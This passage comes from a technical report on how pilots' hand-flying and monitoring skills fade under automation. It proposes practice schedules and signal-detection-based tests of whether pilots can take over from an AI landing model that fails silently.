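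Simulator training did not clearly make up the difference. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how much time pilots had to spend flying manually, and one airline encouraged crews to use full automation in the simulator too. A pilot who conducts evaluations on the FAA's behalf told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during a graded session, to reduce the chance of an error. Pilots can therefore pass a check that permits automation without showing much of how well they fly manually.

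Pilots also had fewer opportunities to fly by hand. The FAA had introduced more than 1,550 automated flight procedures, and seven of the ten busiest US airports had significantly increased their use of satellite-based arrivals between 2010 and 2013. Even crews that followed the 2013 advice exactly might have flown by hand less than before.

The inspector general asked the FAA to develop measures that airlines could use to train and assess monitoring. It also asked for standards to determine whether pilots get enough opportunities to develop, maintain and demonstrate manual skills. The FAA agreed to define monitoring duties but rejected metrics as a basis for training. It accepted the request for standards and cited the manual exercises in its 2013 training rule, which airlines did not have to follow until 2019. The auditors replied that the FAA had not explained how it knew those exercises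 were sufficient, and left both recommendations open.

The 2017 alert and the 2022 circular followed. The circular partly meets the auditors' request by recommending that airlines regularly assess manual proficiency and check their policies against training results and flight data, but it gives no figure for how much practice is enough. The FAA also designed a survey for 324 respondents about what airlines had done in response to the 2017 alert, which suggests that it still lacked clear information about their response.

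In November 2026, the General Aviation Joint Safety Committee, which covers private and other non-airline flying, warned that heavy reliance on autopilots and declining hand-flying skill can contribute to accidents in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Walsh (2026) reports in *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* that the committee estimates about 40 such accidents in a typical year, roughly half of them fatal. The committee recommends regular hand flying and recurrent training.

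It didn't report how many of those accidents involved faded skill, and private pilots train far less than airline crews, so the figure can't serve as an estimate for airlines. One of its warnings applies directly to silent failures. An autopilot that holds heading and altitude can hide a build-up of ice, a fuel imbalance or a faulty sensor, and the pilot may learn of the problem only on taking over.

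### Drills that pilots can predict

Having enough practice sessions doesn't help much if pilots know what will happen in them. In a 2013 experiment, Casner, Geven and Williams gave airline pilots abnormal events in a simulator, both as scripted in common training and less predictably, closer to real flight. Pilots handled the familiar versions well, but their responses were worse and much more varied when the same events came as a surprise. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General cites the experiment as evidence that what pilots rehearse in training may not carry over to real flights.

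A pilot who knows that an engine is about to fail practises responding to the failure but not recognising it. That may be acceptable preparation for an announced handover, since the alarm helps the pilot recognise the problem. But in a silent failure, the pilot must first notice that something is wrong, and this training doesn't practise that step.

Predictable drills may also explain why, in Casner's later study, pilots who had rehearsed puzzling instrument readings in recurrent training did no better than the rest. Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, reports that 81 percent of the study's pilots said they had received considerable training of this kind at some point, but fewer than half said their airline's recurrent training included it. The study had only sixteen pilots, however, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

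By 2022 the FAA had adopted much of this criticism. It warns that many required manual exercises, such as approaches on one engine, are so well known and repetitive that they may not measure a pilot's underlying skill. It suggests instead a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without flight directors, autothrust or guidance from air traffic control. The pilot has to plan the descent and judge speed and height for several minutes, rather than only keep a stable aircraft on course.

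The same guidance recommends running exercises to their natural end. Its main example is a runaway trim, a fault that keeps pushing the nose up or down. Many drills stop once the pilot has taken the immediate actions from memory, but the FAA wants the crew to go on to diagnose the fault, run the checklists, talk to air traffic control and land the damaged aircraft. It also objects to testing a visual approach only from the final approach fix, where the last descent begins, because that checks little beyond hand-eye control.

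A good drill for a landing model would therefore start well before the handover, while the model seemed to be working, and end on the runway. In some sessions the model would stop with an alert, and in others it would drift off course without warning. Some sessions would have no fault, so that pilots couldn't count on one.

Practising with automation that fails may also change how people monitor it afterwards. In a 2008 laboratory experiment, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with a computer aid that diagnosed faults. Some had seen the aid make wrong diagnoses during training, while others had only heard that it could be wrong. The first group later checked more of the evidence before accepting the aid's advice, although they still didn't check everything they should have.

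More checking does not always prevent the final error. According to Gan and Gan, Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that neither training nor instructions had prevented people from missing problems an aid doesn't flag or from following its wrong advice. Including model failures in training seems a reasonable way to improve checking, but a safety case shouldn't assume that it removes over-reliance.

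Research on other professions broadly supports practice but does not settle what form it should take. According to Gan and Gan, a 2020 review by Vlasblom and colleagues found that skill retention in safety-critical jobs depends on initial training, practice or refreshers, and task complexity. Gan and Gan also cite evidence from medical education that simulation with deliberate practice, meaning repeated work on specific weaknesses, has outperformed traditional clinical training for certain skills. They caution that designed exercises may not reproduce the range of cases people meet in routine work.

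### Setting the interval

An airline can estimate how often pilots need practice sessions from how quickly their skill fades. In the earlier example, the share of pilots who stray outside the limits on a hand-flown approach rises from 5 percent just after training to about 18 percent after six months without practice. If the airline can accept at most 15 percent, its pilots need a session about every four and a half months.

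A second calculation shows how good pilots have to be when they leave a session. Gan and Gan consider an organisation that loses 10 percent of its skill each period and has to wait four periods for new training to take effect. To stay at or above the minimum in all four, it has to start with 1.372 times the minimum. In general, if *m* is the share lost per month and the skill has to last *n* months, then

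$$\text{skill after training} = \frac{\text{minimum skill}}{(1-m)^n}$$

A monthly loss of 10 percent is close to the rate implied by Tatel's half-life for accuracy. At that rate, pilots who train every three months have to finish each session with 1.37 times the minimum skill they need, and those who train every six months with 1.88 times. If perfect skill is 1 and a pilot needs at least 0.7 to land safely after a handover, sessions can be at most about 3.4 months apart, even if every session restores perfect skill.

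These figures are for movement skills. Navigation and diagnosis probably need more frequent practice, and licensing rules for US private pilots reflect this. According to Werfelman, a pilot carrying no passengers can go almost two years without flying and still fly under visual rules, but only six months under instrument rules, which are more mentally demanding.

The table gives one possible schedule for pilots who may have to take over from a landing model. The intervals are judgements based on the evidence above, and an airline should adjust them once it has tested its own pilots.

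| Skill | Where to practise | Longest gap | A suitable drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-eye control | Ordinary flights | 1 month | A hand-flown arrival and landing in good conditions |
| Instrument scanning | Ordinary flights, then the simulator for low cloud | 3 months | An approach on raw data with the flight director and autothrottle off |
| Navigation | Simulator | 3 months | An arrival and a missed approach by radio beacon, with a late change of runway |
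| Fault diagnosis | Simulator | 3 months | An unannounced fault, different each time, continued to a landing |

Hand-eye control fades slowly, but it has the shortest practice interval because practising it in service takes no extra time and a small loss of precision can matter close to the ground. Navigation and diagnosis would benefit from more than four sessions a year, and cheaper exercises can provide some of that extra practice. For example, on an ordinary flight, pilots can work out the next altitude and heading from the chart before looking at what the computer has selected.

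The nuclear rules allow another inexpensive format. When a plant uses its real control panel to simulate an emergency, operators discuss what they would do and don't have to move the controls. An airline could hold similar sessions in a parked aircraft or a classroom, giving pilots a set of conflicting instrument readings to explain. These discussions would give pilots practice in reasoning, but not in reasoning while flying, so they should supplement the simulator sessions.

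### Risk, workload and cost

Flying by hand in service is slightly less precise than flying with the autopilot. Casner's pilots missed more altitude assignments by hand than with the autopilot on, though the difference could have been due to chance. EASA also credits automation with more precise routine flying and fewer errors. In busy airspace, a 300-foot error could bring an aircraft too close to another.

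Manual flying also takes attention from the rest of the job. The pilot at the controls has less time to plan ahead, and the other pilot must handle more of the equipment while watching the flight path. The FAA therefore recommends training both pilots to manage workload during manual flight.

Crews can avoid most of this risk by choosing when to practise, and they can turn the autopilot back on if conditions change, which isn't possible after a real failure. But choosing the conditions limits what they learn, as it does when a model hands over only easy approaches, so manual flying in service can't replace the simulator. It is most useful for keeping basic control skills fresh, so that simulator sessions can concentrate on faults and navigation.

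Simulator time is expensive because an airline has to pay for the machine and the instructor and take the crew off the flying roster. But one additional two-hour session each quarter would add only eight hours a year, about 1.3 percent of the 623 flight hours that the pilots in Casner's study averaged in the year before their test. If two pilots share each session, each gets about four hours a year at the controls.

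Four hours may be too little for all the skills in the table, so the airline has to decide what to leave out. For pilots who already land by hand in service, routine landings are the obvious thing to cut. Relief pilots still need those landings in the simulator, so giving every pilot the same four hours would leave relief pilots with the least time for diagnosis.

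## Testing whether operators can still take over

An airline that can give each pilot only about four hours a year at the controls of a simulator needs to know whether those hours are enough. It has to test pilots without the automation, because the figures it already collects don't measure this.

Results with the model running are the most misleading evidence of whether a pilot can take over, because they measure the pilot and the model together. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organisation that performed best with its checker performed worst when the checker failed. Total flight hours include years of watching automation, and *Flying the Needles* found that recent practice predicted precision better than total hours did. Pilots' own opinions are no more reliable, since the pilots Gillen studied were confident but flew below the licence standard.

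Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that 30 percent of the airlines in a survey of just over 20 admitted to limited knowledge of their pilots' manual flying. All the European airlines said they did know, but Sunjoo Advani, whose company ran the survey, questioned some of their answers. Recorded flight data can miss poor technique. At one airline, 25 to 30 percent of pilots used a lot of rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach, but their landings didn't necessarily count as bad.

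### Naming the error

Gan and Gan designed their method for people who review work alongside an automated checker, but most of it also suits a landing model. The tester first specifies the error, the deadline for catching it, and the information the person would still have. "Can the pilot take over?" is too vague to test, so the tester could instead ask whether the pilot notices by 500 feet when the model's estimate of the runway drifts sideways below 1,000 feet without an alert. At a descent rate of 700 feet per minute, that allows about 43 seconds.

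Switching off the model may not remove its influence. Gan and Gan point out that a human reviewer and a second AI model could both rely on the same incorrect reference material. Similarly, a moving map in a cockpit that takes its position from the landing model would repeat the model's mistake, so the simulator has to show the wrong position on the map too.

The test cases should also resemble those an operator would face in a real failure. If a model fails because the lighting or the runway is unlike anything in its training data, the pilot will also face unfamiliar conditions. A test on clear days at the pilot's home airport would then overestimate performance. Casner and colleagues avoided this by using Memphis, where most of their pilots had never flown.

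### Planting errors

Participants must not have seen the test cases before, and someone independent must establish the correct answers. Natural errors are usually too rare to fill a test, so Gan and Gan recommend planting known errors in otherwise verified cases, as software testers do when they insert faults into a working program. The result applies only to the kinds of error planted.

The planted errors have to look real, unlike some of the airport threat images. A proper test also includes cases without errors and counts false alarms, because screeners scored only on the threats they catch can raise their scores by flagging more bags.

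Tests given months apart have to be equally difficult, or lower scores on a harder second test will look like skill decay. Riz à Porta and colleagues measured the difficulty of each threat image by how often screeners missed it over a year, with each image shown at least 29 times. An airline could do the same for planted failures and then build tests of matching difficulty.

### Calculating the ability people have and need

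Gan and Gan score the test with the *d′* of signal detection theory, which is *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*). *H* is the share of planted errors that people catch, and *F* is the share of clean cases they wrongly flag. In their example, people working without their checker catch 50 percent of errors and wrongly flag 5 percent of clean cases, so their *d′* is 0 + 1.645 = 1.645. To catch 90 percent of errors with the same false alarm rate, they would need a *d′* of 1.282 + 1.645 ≈ 2.926.

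The gap is larger than those two numbers suggest. When sources of evidence are independent, their contributions add up in units of *d′* squared:

| Who is checking | Errors caught at 5% false alarms | *d′* | *d′* squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without task-specific training | 12.6% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Trained people without the checker | 50.0% | 1.645 | 2.71 |
| Trained people with the checker | 91.1% | 2.993 | 8.96 |
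| The requirement without the checker | 90.0% | 2.926 | 8.56 |

These people have a trained skill of 2.71 − 0.25 = 2.46 but need 8.56 − 0.25 = 8.31. They have less than a third of the trained skill they need, but they would pass a test that left the checker on.

A test with many planted errors makes people more willing to report one than they would be at work, so the raw hit rate will probably be too high. *d′* largely corrects for this, and the tester can use it to calculate how many errors the same people would catch at their usual false-alarm rate. Someone with a *d′* of 2.926 who raises false alarms on only 1 percent of clean cases at work would catch about 73 percent of errors there, instead of the 90 percent caught in the test.

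The calculation assumes that people's impressions of good cases vary as much as their impressions of bad cases. Testers can check this by asking people how confident they are in each answer. If the assumption is wrong, Gan and Gan recommend a different index.

Testers should also run the same test on the checker alone. In the example, the checker adds 6.25 to people's *d′* squared, so its own *d′* squared should also be 6.25 if people use its evidence fully. A higher value for the checker alone could mean that people defer to it instead of using their own knowledge, or that both rely on the same clues. If the checker reports only pass or fail, some of the difference may come from that coarse output. Repeating the checker's test on current cases can also reveal a silent failure, because its *d′* will fall even if it raises no alert.

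### How many cases a test needs

Small tests give very uncertain results. With *nₑ* error cases and *n*<sub>c</sub> clean cases, the standard error is approximately

$$SE(d') \approx \sqrt{\frac{H(1-H)}{n_e\,\phi(z(H))^2} + \frac{F(1-F)}{n_c\,\phi(z(F))^2}}$$

where *φ* is the height of the normal curve. With 100 cases of each kind, the standard error in the example is about 0.25. A measured hit rate of 50 percent at 5 percent false alarms is then compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 32 to 68 percent. Most of the uncertainty comes from the clean cases, because five false alarms in a hundred are too few to measure the rate well. Using 400 clean cases reduces the standard error to 0.16.

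A test with 100 cases of each kind is enough to show that these people fall far short of the 90 percent requirement, but it can't detect a gradual decline. If trained skill fades by 15 percent per period, as in Gan and Gan's simulation, the first period's loss is 0.37 in units of *d′* squared, while the standard error is about 0.8. By the formula above, each test would need roughly 3,400 cases of each kind for that loss to just reach statistical significance. After four periods without practice, the loss is larger, and about 300 of each would be enough.

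Few pilots will sit through that many cases, so an airline would have to combine results from many pilots. But an average can hide the weakest pilots, so the airline should also look at how much results vary from pilot to pilot.

### Estimating decay from repeated tests

Let *y* be a person's *d′* squared minus the untrained baseline. If a share *q* of it survives each period and practice adds *u*, then

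$$y_{\text{next}} = q\,y + u$$

Suppose *y* falls from 2.46 to 1.28 over four months without practice. About 52 percent remains, which is equivalent to retaining 85 percent each month. When people do practise between tests, the analyst can estimate both *q* and the benefit of practice by regressing each later score on the earlier score and the recorded practice. The records have to show what people actually did, since attendance at a course doesn't prove that anyone learned from it.

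Luck makes this regression overestimate decay. Some people score well on the first test because they guessed right, and they will tend to score lower next time even if their skill hasn't changed. Gan and Gan's solution is to divide the first test into two random halves, A and B, and score them separately. Lucky guesses on one half don't carry over to the other, so what the two scores have in common reflects skill. If nobody practises between tests that are *k* periods apart, the estimate is

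$$q^k = \frac{\text{Cov}(y_{\text{later}},\, y_B)}{\text{Cov}(y_A,\, y_B)}$$

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how closely two scores vary together across people.

Being tested also gives operators practice. An airline that retested the same pilots every month might keep them sharper than their colleagues, so retesting each pilot once, after a randomly chosen gap, would be better.

### The reserve needed until retraining works

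If a model goes out of service, new training takes time to work, and until then an organisation has to rely on the skill its people already have. The earlier formula for the skill pilots need at the end of a practice session also gives the skill people need before such an outage. With a 10 percent loss per period, a four-period wait and a minimum skill of 1, they have to start at 1.372.

Training already scheduled reduces the reserve of skill people need at the start, but only if it arrives early enough. If it adds 0.1 in each of the next three periods, it exactly replaces the loss, and a starting skill of 1 is enough. If the same 0.3 all arrives in the third period, people need to start at 1.235 to still have enough skill at the end of the second.

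The reserve can make a target much stricter than it looks. If people must still catch 90 percent of errors after a four-period wait, with a 15 percent loss per period, they have to catch about 98 percent at the start.

This calculation applies when an airline has to withdraw a landing model from its whole fleet, perhaps after finding a fault. Pilots would then fly every landing themselves, which should restore their control skills and reduce the reserve those skills need. It would help less with fault diagnosis, because most of those flights would have no faults. A single handover leaves no time to retrain, so the pilot needs the minimum skill on every flight.

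### Accepting more false alarms

People who fall short of the target can catch more errors by flagging cases on weaker evidence. In Gan and Gan's example, raising the allowed false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent increases the share of errors caught without the checker from 50.0 to 78.9 percent. For the organisation with the best checker and the least skill, the share caught at the start of an interruption rises from 21.5 to 50.6 percent. The trained skill needed to catch 90 percent of errors falls by about half, from 8.31 to 4.26.

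Whether accepting more false alarms is worthwhile depends on how rare errors are. Suppose the flight-deck equivalent is breaking off the approach whenever something looks slightly wrong, and one approach in a thousand has a real error. Raising the false alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent would add about 150 unnecessary missed approaches per thousand flights and catch 0.29 more errors, or one more error for every 520 extra missed approaches. Missed approaches have their own risks, and Casner's pilots missed more than a fifth of their speed assignments when they flew them by hand. Accepting more false alarms therefore makes sense only for a short period when the airline has good reason to expect errors.

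In the extreme version, the organisation suspends the service and holds back every case. An airline can stop sending flights to airports where the weather would require the landing model, but it has to decide before takeoff. A crew already on approach can divert only while it has enough fuel.

### Adding time and control

Gan and Gan acknowledge that their model measures whether people catch an error but not how long they take. A pilot also has to respond to the error. All of Casner and colleagues' pilots noticed the faulty altimeter, so they would have scored perfectly on that fault in a test of detection alone, but most of them strayed from their altitude.

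A flying test should measure how many pilots complete the whole handover. If 90 percent notice the failure in time, 90 percent of those choose the right response, and 90 percent of those fly it within limits, only about 73 percent complete the handover.

US airlines already have a procedure that could be the basis for such a test. eCFR's *Advanced Qualification Program* (2005) requires airlines that adopt this alternative training scheme to give pilots a "First Look", grading certain tasks before any briefing or practice in that training session, to detect skills that fade between sessions. The FAA's *Advanced Qualification Program* (2017) advises airlines to choose manoeuvres likely to suffer from infrequent practice. A poor attempt carries no penalty, but the crew must train on that manoeuvre until they are proficient.

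First Look needs some changes to work as a test of handovers:

- The FAA lets crews warm up on other manoeuvres first. A pilot who takes over from a landing model gets no warm-up, so the handover should come first.
- Examiners grade manoeuvres on a scale such as 1 to 5, which doesn't measure false alarms. Some runs should have no failure, and examiners should record whether the pilot takes over anyway.
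- The FAA uses the results mainly to judge crews as a group. An airline also needs to find the individual pilots who can't take over safely.

The scheme also allows unannounced checks on ordinary flights, with at least one for each captain every 24 months. These checks can show how pilots monitor the automation, but if it works normally throughout the flight, they don't show whether the pilots could manage without it.

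For control precision, Haslbeck and colleagues recorded how far each pilot strayed from the ideal approach path, both sideways and vertically. They used the largest deviation, which they could compare with the licensing limit, and the root mean square error, which summarises the whole approach:

$$RMSE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i^2}$$

Here *eᵢ* is the deviation at each of *n* moments. Nine pilots exceeded the limit, six sideways and eight vertically, so measuring only one direction would have missed some of them. Haslbeck and Hörmann's *Stirring the Pot* also analysed how pilots moved the sidestick, and found that those who mostly moved it in one direction at a time stayed closer to the path.

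The failure, rather than the operator, should set the pace of the test. *Negative transfer of training*, a simulator study of stall recovery, warns of a possible hazard when pilots can go at their own speed in simulator stalls but are surprised by real ones. If the instructor waits until the pilot is ready, the test would leave out much of the difficulty of a real handover.

| Measure | How to score it | Evidence so far |
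|---|---|---|
| Detection of silent failures | *d′*, counting only failures that the pilot notices in time | Standard in laboratories, untested for landing models |
| Time to recognise the failure | Seconds from its start to the pilot's first remark or action | No established limit for this task |
| Time to regain control | Seconds until path and speed are back within limits and stay there | Untested |
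| Path precision | Largest deviation and RMSE, sideways and vertically | Haslbeck and colleagues used both with 57 airline pilots |
| Control movements | Pattern of sidestick inputs | Haslbeck and Hörmann found a link with precision and recent practice |
| Diagnosis | Whether the pilot compares instruments and identifies the fault | Casner and colleagues recorded both with 16 pilots |
| Complete handover | Share of runs in which the pilot succeeds at every step | Untested |

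An airline can't put each pilot through 100 failures and 100 clean runs in a full simulator, but it could measure *d′* by showing pilots short recordings of cockpit displays and asking whether the aircraft is still on course. At 30 seconds each, 200 recordings would take 100 minutes. Nobody has shown that a good score on such recordings predicts what a pilot would notice in flight, so the airline would have to compare the scores with simulator results.

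If 29 randomly chosen pilots each face one unexpected failure in a simulator and all complete the handover, the airline can be 95 percent confident that at least 90 percent of its pilots would do so in that scenario. If one pilot fails, the airline needs 45 successes among 46 pilots to reach the same conclusion. The airline has to choose the pilots itself, as in Haslbeck's study, so that confident volunteers don't skew the result.

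Pilots also have to trust the purpose of the test. Respondents to the survey that Halldale describes said pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear showing up in the airline's flight-data monitoring. First Look's no-penalty rule reduces that fear. An airline could keep the rule for most results while requiring extra training for anyone whose performance is unsafe.

The FAA lets an airline lengthen its training cycle only if the airline can show that pilots keep their skills on the current schedule and has good reason to expect no unsafe loss on the longer one. An airline could apply the same rule to coverage, letting the model handle more landings only after pilots pass unaided tests at the current level.

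### A study that could isolate the effect of automation

These tests can show that pilots have become worse, but not why. To find out whether automation is responsible, Gan and Gan propose a stepped-wedge study, in which teams start using a checking tool in random order. Every team eventually gets the tool, but at any given time some have used it for longer than others. The analysis has to allow for calendar time, because the share of teams with the tool rises during the study and other things may be changing too.

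The researchers would test everyone before the tool arrives. They would then record how much people rely on it, how much they practise and how well they do with it, and regularly test them without it. They would also randomly assign some people, separately, to training that replaces the lost practice. If that training prevented a decline in performance without the tool, lost practice would be the likely cause. The researchers would have to measure what people learned from the training, since equal hours don't guarantee equal learning.

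Some results would count against Gan and Gan's account. If people practised less but performed just as well without the tool, skill in that task might fade very little. If cheap training kept everyone at the required level, a better tool need not leave people less prepared. If people and the tool missed the same errors, it would be wrong to add their contributions together.

An airline could run a version of this by introducing a landing model at its bases in random order and testing pilots in the simulator every few months. It would need enough bases to separate the model's effect from differences in routes and weather, and enough pilots to detect small losses. Simply comparing pilots before and after the model arrives costs less and can still reveal a decline, but it can't separate lost skill from changes in effort or in the cases pilots handle. Either way, the airline has to first test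 pilots before the model enters service, because it can't measure their starting skill later.
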